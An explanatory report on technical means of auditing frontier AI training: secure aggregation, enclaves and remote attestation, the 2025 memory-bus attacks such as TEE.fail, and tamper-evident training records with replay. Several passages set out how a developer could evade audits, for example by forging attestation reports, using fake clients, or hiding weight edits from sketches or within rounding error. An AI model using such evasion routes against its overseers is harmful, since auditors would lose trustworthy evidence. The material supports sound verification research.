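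| SPEAR++, which only observes | First layer of 1,000 neurons | At most about 65 examples | Whole batch |
| Subtraction, only observing | Fully connected first layer | Up to 128 ImageNet photographs | 94–100% |
| Subtraction, with a dishonest server | Fully connected first layer | 300 examples | 98% |
| Subtraction on text, by another client | Language model | Up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension | Up to 80.2% of sentences, word for word |

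The image attacks need a first layer in which every neuron sees the whole input, and many modern networks lack one. The text attack is more worrying, because the attacker is an ordinary participant who never sees anyone's individual update. If $c$ clients take part, the attacker knows the average gradient $G$, because the server sends everyone the new model. It also knows its own gradient, so it can compute the average of the others:

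$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

It works out from $R$ which tokens the others' texts contained, assembles likely sentences from them, and tests whether each sentence would have left the traces it finds in $R$. It subtracts the sentences that pass and starts again. Every sentence it accepted was genuine. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent a token. For a model with a hidden dimension of 1,000, the record covers up to 4,000 tokens from all the other clients together.

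Secure aggregation does not defend against this attack, which starts from the average that the protocol is meant to deliver. In the terms of Trask and colleagues' structured transparency framework, it provides input privacy but not output privacy. The usual way to add output privacy is differential privacy, which somewhat reduces accuracy.

Shrikanth and colleagues assume that each client reports the gradient of a single step. In ordinary federated averaging, clients take many steps before reporting, which should blur the traces of their data. But attacks on combined gradients have improved quickly. *SOMP* (2026), published a few months earlier, describes an attack for servers that improved on earlier ones most when texts were long and batches were large. An auditor should therefore treat a gradient from a frontier run as nearly as sensitive as the text behind it.

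### Dishonest servers and fake clients

A server can isolate one client's input without colluding with real clients by creating fake ones. If it runs 99 fake clients alongside one real one, it knows every other input in the total and can subtract them. The fake clients also receive all the shares of the real client's secrets, so the server has them.

Bonawitz and colleagues prevented this in 2017 by assuming a public register in which each client enters its own key and nobody can enter one for another client. In the workshop version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues had accepted the risk that the server would tamper with the key exchange. They thought this risk was almost unavoidable because phones have no independent way of identifying each other, but suggested that a trusted outsider or an enclave could handle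 the exchange.

A server can also cheat with real clients. According to Marx and colleagues, such attacks work even when secure aggregation covers many clients, because a single server chooses who takes part and which model each client receives. If it sends one client the true model and the rest a doctored one that makes their updates zero, the sum is the first client's update.

Newer protocols restrict what the server can do. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), the server must publish a commitment to the list of public keys, and clients check every key they receive against it, which stops the server from changing the list later. Signed messages then record whose data the server included. The protocol still assumes that the clients registered honestly.

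Fake participants are easier to detect in oversight than among ten thousand anonymous phones, which nobody can confirm belong to ten thousand people, because the list of frontier developers is short and public. The equivalent of a fake client would be a subsidiary or a friendly start-up that registers as a separate company, and a regulator can check who owns it.

### Hidden updates and poisoning

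Secrecy protects cheating clients as well as honest ones. In the first example, client 3 could have entered 90 instead of 4. The total would have wrapped round from 104 to 4, and the server could not have detected the problem. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) calls this the "verification blind spot".

When the server can read the individual updates, it has several ways to limit the damage. Suppose five clients send 4, 5, 5, 6 and 80. The last client pulls the mean up to 20, but the median is 5. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives 5.3. For real updates, the server applies such a rule to each weight separately. These rules require the individual values, and secure aggregation would give the server only the total, 100.

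Nath and Kasyap compromise by adding up the updates in random clusters of four or five clients and comparing the cluster totals. They designed this for quantum hardware, but the clustering does not depend on it. Each client then hides among only three or four others. The server also has to throw out the honest members of a suspicious cluster along with the cheat, so with 100 clients in clusters of five, it could lose half the updates if ten cheats were each in a different cluster.

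Updates can also be split between non-colluding servers, which can compute a trimmed mean without any of them seeing the values. Marx and colleagues do this with a simplified version of the rule, because the full one is slow under multi-party computation. Even full visibility of the updates may not be enough to stop an attack. Marx and colleagues cite PoisonedFL, which got past eight leading defences without any knowledge of the honest clients' models.

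A client can also prove that its hidden update is not too large. The usual measure of size is the norm:

$$\lVert x \rVert_2 = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$$

Limiting the norm, or size, of each client's update helps because attackers often multiply their updates to outweigh everyone else's. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues found that even one zero-knowledge proof per client would require more resources than the rest of the protocol. The overhead has fallen since but remains high. The ACORN protocol uses zero-knowledge proofs to enforce a limit on the norm. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 1,024 clients, it took 216 seconds, about 37 times as long as SecAgg+ without the proofs.

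Aion avoids the proofs by keeping the masks small, so that the aggregators can measure the masked update directly. In tests on two sets of images, this blocked every attack even when half the clients were malicious. But small masks hide less. A mask drawn from the full range hides a number completely, whereas Liu and colleagues limit masks to a fraction of the largest entry in the previous round's overall update, such as a fifth. If that entry was 10, the masks are at most 2, and a masked value of 7 means the true value is between 5 and 9. They could not loosen the limit much, because the filter became unreliable once masks exceeded about a quarter of the largest entry on one dataset and a fifth on the other.

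All these bounds concern size, and an update can stay within the limit and still be false.

### Why this cannot verify one developer's run

When only one developer contributes, the sum equals the value that developer wants to keep secret. Treating the developer's chips as the clients might seem to solve this. In a large run, groups of chips compute gradients on separate parts of each batch, and the training program averages them, much as a federated server does. An auditor could receive the average without seeing what any one group produced.

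But the average is the gradient for the whole step, which is what the developer wants to protect. The auditor would also have no evidence that the chips computed it from the declared data, because the developer controls all of these clients and can make them report whatever it likes. This is the fake-client problem again, with the developer in place of the server.

### Pooling figures from several developers

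Sums are useful when several developers each hold a figure they will not show to their rivals. A government might want to know how much compute the industry used for training in a year, or how many serious security incidents it had. Suppose developers A, B, C and D used 31, 12, 44 and 8 units of compute, where a unit is $10^{25}$ operations. Each could split its figure between two auditors who act as non-colluding servers, and the auditors would publish only the total, 95.

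How well this protects them depends on who takes part. Developer A knows its own figure and can subtract it:

| Participants | Published total | What A can work out |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 43 | B used 12 |
| A, B and C | 87 | B and C used 56 together |
| A, B, C and D | 95 | B, C and D used 64 together |

Two participants are too few because each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. In the formula for $R$, setting $c = 2$ makes the "average of the others" a single company's secret. With three participants, B can expose C's figure by telling A its own. In general, companies that pool their figures learn the sum of everyone else's, so at least two companies have to stay out of the pool, and each has to trust the other not to join it.

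The 2017 protocol gives similar guarantees if the developers use a single server and pairwise masks. For four clients, its rule sets the threshold at three and tolerates one client colluding with the server. The server then learns only a sum that covers at least two honest companies. For figures this sensitive, the developers might reasonably insist on more participants, but there are few frontier developers.

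Outside knowledge weakens the protection further. Epoch AI and others publish estimates of the compute used to train well-known models. If these put the combined figure for B and D at about 20, A can estimate C's at about 44. The largest developer is the easiest to expose because its figure makes up most of what remains after the subtraction.

Publishing more than one total can also reveal individual figures. If D withdraws and the others publish a corrected total of 87, everyone learns that D's figure was 8. Dropout recovery, which is useful with phones, would cause this leak automatically if the server had already published the first total. The developers should fix the list and minimum number of participants in advance, and publish one total per period. Even yearly totals can approximately reveal a company's figure when it joins or leaves, if the others' figures have changed little.

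The same method can count yes-or-no answers. To count the developers that used more than 40 units, each developer enters 1 for yes or 0 for no. The total here is 1. C knows that it exceeded the limit, and the other three learn that one company did. A total of 0 or 4 would reveal every company's answer. Questions that can't be answered with a sum, such as the size of the largest run, need general multi-party computation.

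If C reports 14 instead of 44, the total falls to 65, and nobody can see why. The defences against poisoning do little here. A proof that the figure is in a permitted range wouldn't catch the lie, because 14 is in any sensible range, though the proof would take little computation, since each company submits one number (ACORN's 216 seconds covered about ten million). Trimming would make things worse. It works in federated learning to the extent that honest clients send similar updates, whereas honest developers differ greatly in size. A trimmed mean would throw out C's figure if it honestly reported 44, but keep it if it falsely reported 14.

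C may well have a motive to lie, for instance if a high total would bring stricter rules for the industry, so each figure needs evidence before it enters the sum. A developer could publish a commitment to its figure, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can find the figure by hashing every plausible value. An auditor who has checked the developer's records would sign the commitment, and the developer would then give a zero-knowledge proof that the number it submitted is the one in the signed commitment. C could then leave out the 30 units only if its auditor missed them or agreed to overlook them, and the total would be as reliable as the weakest of the four audits.

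## Running the checks inside enclaves

Secure aggregation only adds numbers, whereas most audit checks run a whole program on the developer's files, such as a search through the training data or a set of test questions for the model. An enclave can run almost any program, but using one requires trusting the company that made the chip.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Most current enclaves hold an entire virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs running as if they had a computer to themselves. AMD and Intel build this feature into their server processors, as SEV-SNP and TDX respectively. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops other software on the computer from changing it, including the software a cloud operator uses to manage its customers' virtual machines.

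Remote attestation is meant to stop the operator from passing off an ordinary machine as an enclave. Suppose auditor C wants to send hazardous test questions to an enclave in someone else's data centre:

1. *Measured start.* The processor hashes the first software it loads, the firmware. The firmware hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and so on up to the test program. Any change to this software changes a hash.
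2. *A key pair.* The test program creates a private key, which never leaves the enclave, and a matching public key.
3. *A signed report.* The hardware signs a report that covers the hashes and the public key. Each chip has its own signing key, and the chip maker issues a certificate to show that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. *The check.* C verifies the signature and the certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved.
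5. *Release.* C encrypts the questions with the public key and sends them. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt them.

The report has to cover the public key. Otherwise, the operator could forward a genuine report with its own key and then read the questions.

C also needs to know which source code produced the approved hashes. If the code is public and the build is reproducible, C can compile it and see whether the hashes match. Google's open-source enclave software, Project Oak, starts with firmware so small that one expert can review all of it. The layers above it are larger, especially if they include Linux, and C has to trust those too.

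### One upload in Google's system

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google rebuilt the server side of federated learning around enclaves. Google first used the design for a counting task. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses it to find common words missing from its dictionary. The server should learn which new words are popular, but not who typed them.

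Google first starts a service called the ledger inside an enclave. The ledger creates a key pair, keeps the private key in its memory and publishes the public one with an attestation. A phone downloads these along with an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, their order and settings, and how many times each may run. The phone checks the attestation and confirms that the ledger's software and the policy appear in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so Google cannot secretly give one phone a special policy.

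The phone then encrypts its words with a fresh key and encrypts that key with the ledger's public key. This second encryption ties the key to the policy, so the key cannot be recovered if someone substitutes a different policy. Google stores the upload but cannot read it.

Later, a processing program in another enclave requests the phone's key from the ledger and presents its own attestation. The ledger releases the key only if the policy names that program for that step and the permitted number of uses has not run out. For Gboard, the first program limits how many words each phone can contribute, then makes partial counts and encrypts them under the same policy. The next program sums the counts, adds random noise and drops every word whose count falls below a threshold. Only the resulting list leaves the enclaves unencrypted.

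The ledger handles keys but never the data, so its workload does not grow with the size of the files. That would matter in an audit, where the training data may be enormous.

With this system, Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The earlier method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users, because each phone had to add noise to its own data before uploading. The new system also has a stronger privacy guarantee. Differential privacy measures protection by a number, $\varepsilon$. Leaving aside a tiny probability of failure, changing one phone's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the server looked at individual uploads, the earlier method guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 10$ per day, a factor of about 22,000. The new system guarantees $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per week, a factor of 3. This guarantee holds even if every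 other phone is fake, which is not true of secure aggregation alone.

The noise would fail to protect individual phones if the operator could repeat the count at will. Averaging 100 runs with fresh noise would shrink the noise tenfold. An operator could also run the count once with a particular phone and once without it, and subtract. The ledger therefore records every use in the same memory that holds its private key. Restarting the ledger to erase the record also destroys the key, which makes the uploads unreadable. To avoid losing everything in a crash, Google runs several copies of the ledger, which have to agree on what has already happened.

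### Who would have to fail

Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy guarantee holds if *either* the hardware works as its maker promises *or* the people who write the platform's software and run its machines are uncompromised. An attacker would need both a flaw in the chip and an insider willing to exploit it. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of a breach is 0.25%.

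They left several threats out of scope:

- physical attacks, such as interfering with the power supply or listening to the traffic between the processor and its memory, which they considered very sophisticated and without a known remedy;
- side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, message sizes or the pattern of memory accesses;
- flaws in the processor or in the software inside the enclave.

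They acknowledge that the system is therefore not fully robust against a malicious data centre operator. This is tolerable for a keyboard, because Google would risk a scandal and learn only a few words. In an audit, however, the operator may be the developer under suspicion. If it is certain to exploit any flaw it finds, the 0.25% rises back to 5%.

How much protection the enclave adds depends on where it runs:

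| Location of the enclave | Developer's weights | Auditors' test questions | Correctness of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data centre | Stay on the developer's premises | Depend on the hardware alone | Depends on the hardware alone |
| Auditor's premises | Depend on the hardware alone | Stay on the auditor's premises | Depends on the hardware alone |
| Independent operator's data centre | Safe if the hardware or the operator is sound | Safe if the hardware or the operator is sound | Safe if the hardware or the operator is sound |

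In all three locations, the program the parties approved must also be free of leaks and errors. Only an independent operator preserves Google's either/or guarantee for both sides. A cloud company that has invested in the developer would be a poor candidate.

### Integrity without secrecy

A developer that trains its own model on its own machines doesn't need to hide the work from itself, but auditors need evidence that the training happened as declared. *ExclaveFL*, from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes an "exclave", a kind of enclave that protects programs and data against changes but not against being read.

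An advantage of giving up secrecy is that an exclave keeps no signing key in its memory. The key stays in a separate security processor on the chip. Many known attacks on enclaves extract secrets, which may include a key that lets the attacker impersonate the enclave and send false data or reports.

ExclaveFL divides training into tasks and runs each in its own exclave. For every task, the hardware signs fingerprints of the inputs, code and outputs. An auditor can then link the tasks into a graph by matching one task's output to the next one's input. If somebody alters the model between two tasks, the fingerprints don't match and the graph is missing a link. If a participant swaps its dataset in the fifth round, an unfamiliar dataset fingerprint appears in that round. Skipping a task changes the shape of the graph.

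The tests used four clients and small models. Training GPT-2, the largest at 137 million weights, was 9% slower than with no protection. LeNet was 29% slower because its training is so short that fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. Signing a report took 14 milliseconds whatever the size of the data, but hashing one gigabyte took 675 milliseconds. At that speed, one machine would need 135 seconds to hash a checkpoint with 100 billion 16-bit weights, which takes up 200 gigabytes. Hashing a checkpoint after each of a million training steps would take more than four years, but hashing one every few hours would add little time. A developer could speed this up by hashing different parts of the checkpoint on different machines.

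No chip had an exclave mode when the researchers built their prototype, so they used ordinary AMD enclaves. They think modern server processors would need only minor firmware extensions to support one. In an audit, exclaves would suit the training itself and some searches of the data. If auditor B's search terms are public, the developer can run the search on its own machines and send B the signed result. If B is looking for dangerous sequences from a secret list, the search needs an enclave that also keeps the list secret.

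### The same design in an audit

Suppose the developer and auditors A, B and C want to put C's hazardous questions to one checkpoint. They first agree on a policy like this:

- *Program:* the test code with this fingerprint, which all four parties have reviewed.
- *Inputs:* the checkpoint with this fingerprint, and the question file with that one.
- *Uses:* one.
- *Output:* the percentage of hazardous questions that the model answered correctly, rounded to a whole number and sent to all four parties at once.

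The developer checks that the code cannot leak the weights, and the auditors check that it runs every question through the model and scores the answers properly. The developer encrypts the weights, C encrypts the questions, and a ledger releases both keys only to an enclave running the approved program. The model's answers, which could be as dangerous as the questions, never leave the enclave.

Limiting the number of uses protects auditors from selective reporting. Suppose a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck. A developer that can test 20 similar checkpoints and report only the best has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass, if the results are independent. The policy should therefore either name a single checkpoint or require the ledger to publish every run.

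Google's way of handling proprietary code does not carry over to audits. Some of its customers want to process the phones' data with code that outsiders cannot inspect. Eichner and colleagues allow this if the code handles one user's data at a time and the system clears its state before the next user. Noise added afterwards then limits what the code can reveal about any one user, even if the code is malicious. In an audit, the proprietary code would be the developer's software for running the model. That software could detect the test and substitute harmless answers, which noise would not prevent. As with the training code, an auditor has to read the software in confidence, unless the parties can run the model with public software instead.

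OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried a simpler version of this arrangement. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied a set of biology questions with code to run them. Anthropic could see the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the weights. Both sides had to approve the computation, and the enclave produced certificates to prove that it had run only the approved code. Once the files were in place, the test took under two hours.

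The trial used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and questions from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset. Neither side had a secret to lose or a reason to attack the enclave or supply a false model. The trial therefore showed that a company and a government body could agree on a procedure and carry it out, but it involved no training and no model that needed many accelerators. The later tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did put real secrets at stake, but they ran in the developer's own cloud, where the prompts and the result have the weaker protection.

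Beers and Toner concluded from the GPT-2 trial that larger models would need significant engineering, but that the foundational research problems were already solved. Chip makers have since done much of that engineering. The conclusion that the research problems were solved looks too optimistic after the attacks that researchers published later in 2025.

OpenMined was working on a way for auditors to hide their code as well as their data. This would stop a developer from preparing for a test by reading the code. But the developer could no longer check that the program doesn't leak the weights, so it would have to rely on strict limits on the program's output.

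### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, research groups in Europe and the United States published three physical attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores there, but identical data at the same address can produce the same encrypted result each time, so an attacker can learn by watching for repetitions. Eichner and colleagues had noted this property of AMD's chips in 2024.

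Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail device costs less than $1,000 in ordinary parts, and the researchers used it to extract secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. In some cases these included attestation signing keys from fully updated machines. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

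Forgery is a worse threat to an audit than eavesdropping. A developer with a stolen signing key could produce a valid-looking report of a safety test that never took place. It could also pose as an enclave and collect the auditors' questions. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys also let workloads run without the protection on NVIDIA's accelerators.

The chip makers do not plan to fix this in existing products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD and Arm took the same position on Battering RAM, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers developed Battering RAM, says the weakness is in the hardware architecture and is hard to fix with software. Maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

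The makers' position is defensible if the customer trusts the data centre and worries mainly about other customers or remote hackers. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. He is right in the case of audits. TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system's core, and a developer has both on its own servers, along with skilled engineers and as much time as they need.

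Exclaves would resist some of these attacks better than others. ExclaveFL notes that Intel keeps its attestation key inside an enclave, whereas AMD keeps its key in the security processor, away from main memory. A device that only reads memory traffic should not be able to read a key stored there. But Battering RAM can also change the contents of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker can use it on AMD systems to insert a backdoor into a protected virtual machine without raising suspicion. An exclave would then sign a valid-looking report for a program that someone had altered after it started.

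Auditors can reduce the risk by controlling the room where the machines are kept. Since each chip has its own signing key, they could accept reports only from a list of machines they have inspected and sealed, preferably on neutral premises. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a similar standard, in which hardware must reveal tampering but need not withstand every attack. Sealing is feasible for a few servers that run safety tests, but much harder for a whole training cluster, because technicians constantly need to replace parts.

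### From one accelerator to a training cluster

Most of the computation in a frontier training run happens on accelerators such as NVIDIA's GPUs rather than on processors like Intel's and AMD's, so the accelerators need their own protection. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a key into each chip that the GPU uses to sign reports. Before a protected job starts, a verification service checks the GPU's report together with one from the host processor. The owner of the weights can then release the key that decrypts them.

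Ansari's survey, dated April 2026, says that this protection does not yet support several GPUs working together, and concludes that it suits small checks on single GPUs better than whole training runs. The survey relies on an earlier report for this, and NVIDIA's documents show that it is out of date:

| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches in one server | Unencrypted |
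| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack | Encrypted |

The Hopper entry comes from NVIDIA's announcement of the feature. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists Hopper and Blackwell chips for use in groups. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's protection.

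Running a finished model inside an enclave now carries only a small speed penalty. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on a model with 397 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as the largest version tested with ExclaveFL. Protection reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. A model's size is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a safety test inside an enclave.

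Those figures do not cover training, in which accelerators exchange far more data. Eichner and colleagues found that enclaves slow down work that moves a lot of data much more than work that mainly computes. The best indication of the penalty for training is ExclaveFL's 9% for GPT-2. At that rate, a 58-day run on 100,000 chips would take about six days longer, but the actual penalty at that scale could be quite different.

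A run on 100,000 GPUs would fill 1,389 of the new racks. Even if each rack can attest to itself, somebody still has to establish that all of them worked on the same run and that nobody changed the data travelling between them. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, NVIDIA's Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a solution for several machines together, but list open problems, including how to link separate components into a single trusted system. Without that link, a cheat could have a genuine chip answer the verifier's challenge on behalf of a different machine, or swap one component for another. They also report inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

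Ansari's conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form. Auditors can plausibly test a large finished model in an enclave on one server or rack, but attesting a whole frontier training run still requires solving open problems.

### Several auditors, one chip maker

Three auditors who verify the same attestation are not fully independent, even if each has its own staff, software and funding, because all three check a signature that goes back to the same manufacturer. If someone steals a signing key, or the manufacturer certifies a false one, all three will accept the same forgery.

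Let $p$ be the chance that an auditor fails for reasons of its own, and $q$ the chance that the hardware lets a forgery through. With $n$ auditors, a false result gets past everyone with probability

$$q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

If $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 2%, one auditor would miss the forgery 6.9% of the time, and three would all miss it 2.01% of the time. Adding more auditors could not bring the figure below 2%.

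Adding chip makers can help or hurt, depending on how the system combines them. A protected Hopper or Blackwell GPU relies on NVIDIA and also on Intel or AMD, so a failure by either company can undermine the result. If each independently fails 2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 3.96%. Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own processors, which removes the reliance on a second company but leaves NVIDIA alone to vouch for the entire rack.

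The auditors would benefit from having two makers only if they required agreement between them. They could run the same test on hardware from unrelated companies and accept the score only if the two results nearly match. A forgery would then require both to fail, which has a probability of 0.04%. But a failure in either could expose the weights and questions, so the risk of a leak would rise from 2% to 3.96%. That added risk is worth accepting when the test questions are public, but not when they are about pathogens.

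Eichner and colleagues suggest using secure multi-party computation to spread trust across several enclaves without copying the secrets into each. Each share of the work would run in an enclave from a different manufacturer, perhaps in a different company's data centre, so an attacker would have to break several enclaves to learn anything. Eichner and colleagues consider this practical for small jobs such as the ledger and the final addition. In an audit, it could keep any one manufacturer's failure from exposing the ledger's keys. The test itself would remain exposed, because running a large model under multi-party computation would be far too slow, so the weights and questions would still have to be held together in one machine's memory.

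The attacks of 2025 also cast doubt on the assumption that different manufacturers' chips fail independently. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD because they encrypt memory in a similar way, and it reached NVIDIA's accelerators through them. The problem may be worse between rival states, because one side's government may have influence over the only suitable chip maker. Parties in that position need methods that don't depend on chips both sides trust, such as replaying parts of the training run on machines that each side has checked itself.

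## Recording a training run and showing that the record is complete

An auditor who reruns part of a training run needs a record of the original run to compare the result with. Only the developer saw the original run, so the developer has to write the record. The auditor therefore needs a way to stop the developer from changing it after learning which parts the auditor will check.

### A record the developer cannot rewrite

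Training moves from one state to the next. If $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $s_t$ for the optimizer's state and $b_t$ for the batch, the training program $f$ computes

$$(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = f(w_t, s_t, b_t)$$

For every training step, the developer records commitments to the state before the step, the batch, and the state after the step. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so changing one entry would change the hash in every later entry. Once the auditor holds the latest hash, the developer cannot alter any earlier entry without the auditor noticing.

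The auditor first checks that the recorded state after each step matches the recorded state before the next one. This only requires comparing fingerprints, so the auditor can do it for the whole run. The auditor then replays randomly chosen steps to see whether they give the recorded results. If the record begins with the declared initial weights and ends with the finished model, a developer that secretly trained on other data must have falsified at least one step in between. The auditor has to choose which steps to replay after the developer has committed to the results, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could falsify only the other steps.

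An auditor can replay a step weeks later only if somebody kept the state from just before it. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, saving the weights at each of a million steps would take 200 petabytes, and saving the optimizer's state would take more. Saving the weights every 1,000 steps would take 200 terabytes, but the auditor might then have to replay hundreds of steps to reach the one it chose.

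### Training Witnesses

The method that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026 avoids most of this storage by deciding at once whether to replay a step, while the machine can still recover the old state. Recording software runs beside the training program on the developer's own machines:

1. *Opening entry.* The software commits to the initial weights, the optimizer's state and the compiled program for one training step. It also measures the program's size, because a developer could hide training data inside a large program.
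2. *Before the step.* It fingerprints the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch.
3. *After the step.* It fingerprints the new weights and optimizer's state.
4. *The draw.* It hashes these entries together with a single-use number and secret material to produce a random-looking number, which selects 1% of steps for a challenge. The developer cannot predict the draw because it depends on results already in the record.
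5. *The challenge.* For a selected step, the software restores the old state, runs the committed program again and compares the results.
6. *Signing.* It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once.

A developer might keep restarting a dishonest run until the draw happened to miss every false step. The protocol therefore allows only one attempt per single-use number and counts an aborted run as a failure.

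The fingerprint of the weights has to be fast, since the software computes it at every step. Liu and Sharma use a sketch, which combines the weights in each row of a weight matrix along a few random directions and hashes the results. Take a row of three weights, (10, 5, 0), and one direction, (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). The sketch is

$$0.48 \times 10 + 0.60 \times 5 + 0.64 \times 0 = 7.8$$

Raising the first weight to 11 would change the value from 7.8 to 8.28. To keep it at 7.8, someone cheating would have to change at least two weights in the right proportion, for instance to (15, 1, 0). With $l$ directions, a change that leaves the sketch unchanged must alter at least $l+1$ weights in the row.

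That still leaves a small blind spot. With 20 directions, a cheat could leave the sketch unchanged by altering as few as 21 weights in one row. A challenge compares the sketch and the optimizer's whole state, but it directly compares only one randomly chosen weight. In a model with two billion weights, that comparison would catch one of the 21 altered weights about once in 100 million challenges. Training on undeclared data would normally change the optimizer's state too, so the weakness mainly concerns direct edits to the weights. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this weakness in a model with 100 million weights, by changing the model's behaviour on chosen passages without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every attempt they report, but the mathematical guarantee against such edits is much weaker than the experiments suggest.

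Their largest test trained a model with 2.02 billion weights across two NVIDIA H100 chips. With 1% of steps challenged, training with recording took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At the same ratio, a 58-day frontier run would take up to 11 days longer. In a smaller test, most of the extra time went on copying the optimizer's state out of the chips and writing the record. Replaying 1% of the steps explains little of the slowdown.

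### What the record certifies, and on whose word

A valid record is evidence that the committed program turned the initial weights into the finished model using the recorded batches and nothing else. It also contains short fingerprints of every passage of a fixed length, so a verifier can check whether a given text was in the batches. Checking for undeclared additions requires the model but not the training data, while checking a claim that the developer left a text out requires both. In an audit of a secret model, both checks would have to run inside an enclave or a sealed room.

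The verifier can confirm that the training program stayed the same without seeing it. This lets a developer protect its methods, but the record then proves nothing about what the program rewards, so one auditor still has to read the code.

The guarantee also excludes any training done before the record's first entry. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the initial weights, because they want the method to work for already trained models. A developer could therefore train on prohibited data for a month and record the resulting weights as the starting point. For a run that begins from scratch, the developer and the auditor could prevent this by generating the initial weights from a random number they choose together.

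The most doubtful assumption is that the recording software can keep its signing keys secret on a machine that the suspect controls. Liu and Sharma scrambled the software's code to make the keys hard to extract, and they also describe a slower version that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead. To test the fast version, they asked a coding agent running Kimi K3 to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise and do not claim that the scrambling is fully secure. It may be enough for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard where researchers certify their training runs. But a frontier developer could assign a team of engineers to the forgery for months, so an audit would need stronger protection, such as running the recorder in an enclave on a sealed machine.

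### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Replay is complicated because the same computation doesn't always give exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and a cluster may add in a different order when the work is spread over more machines. If two results differ even in the last digit, their hashes are completely different.

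Liu and Sharma's software avoids most of this problem by replaying each step on the same machine with the same compiled program. An auditor who does not trust that machine must either reproduce its conditions exactly or allow for small differences.

*OVIG* takes the second approach. Before training starts, the model's owner runs a short stretch of honest training on several kinds of chip and measures the range of differences between their gradients. The tests used ten GPUs, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The owner triples this range as a safety margin and publishes it. After training, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches and rejects any whose gradients fall outside the published range.

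In tests on language and image models, this caught every instance of skipped work, outdated gradients, reduced precision and altered data. The experimenters also designed an attack to stay within the permitted range, but it failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. The committee's checks added 14.3% to the computation. The provider saved its state only every 2,000 steps, which cut storage 1,996-fold compared with saving at every step. Attacks on the optimizer's state were outside the scope. The committee also sees the data it replays.

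Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that a dishonest machine can use the allowance for honest error to hide manipulations too small to fail a check individually. In their system, an enclave on an ordinary processor rechecks random pieces of work from unprotected GPUs. It also keeps a running total of the differences it has tolerated and rejects the run if the total exceeds a set limit. The system added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models.

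How much an attacker can hide depends on the number format. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmful change could be hidden within normal rounding error. In checks on a model's answers, rounding errors in the 16-bit format bfloat16 were often as large as the changes an attacker needed. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the attacks stood out. Checks on training were safer because poisoning the weights took changes far larger than the rounding error, even in the 16-bit format.

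Exact replay would remove the problem, and it is becoming more practical. Cankaya and colleagues note that running a finished model already gives identical results in many systems if the hardware, software and batches stay the same. They also note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released code for exact repetition in a frontier model, with little reported loss of speed. For an audit, the developer would have to log every detail that affects the order of additions, such as software versions and how it divided the work among the chips.

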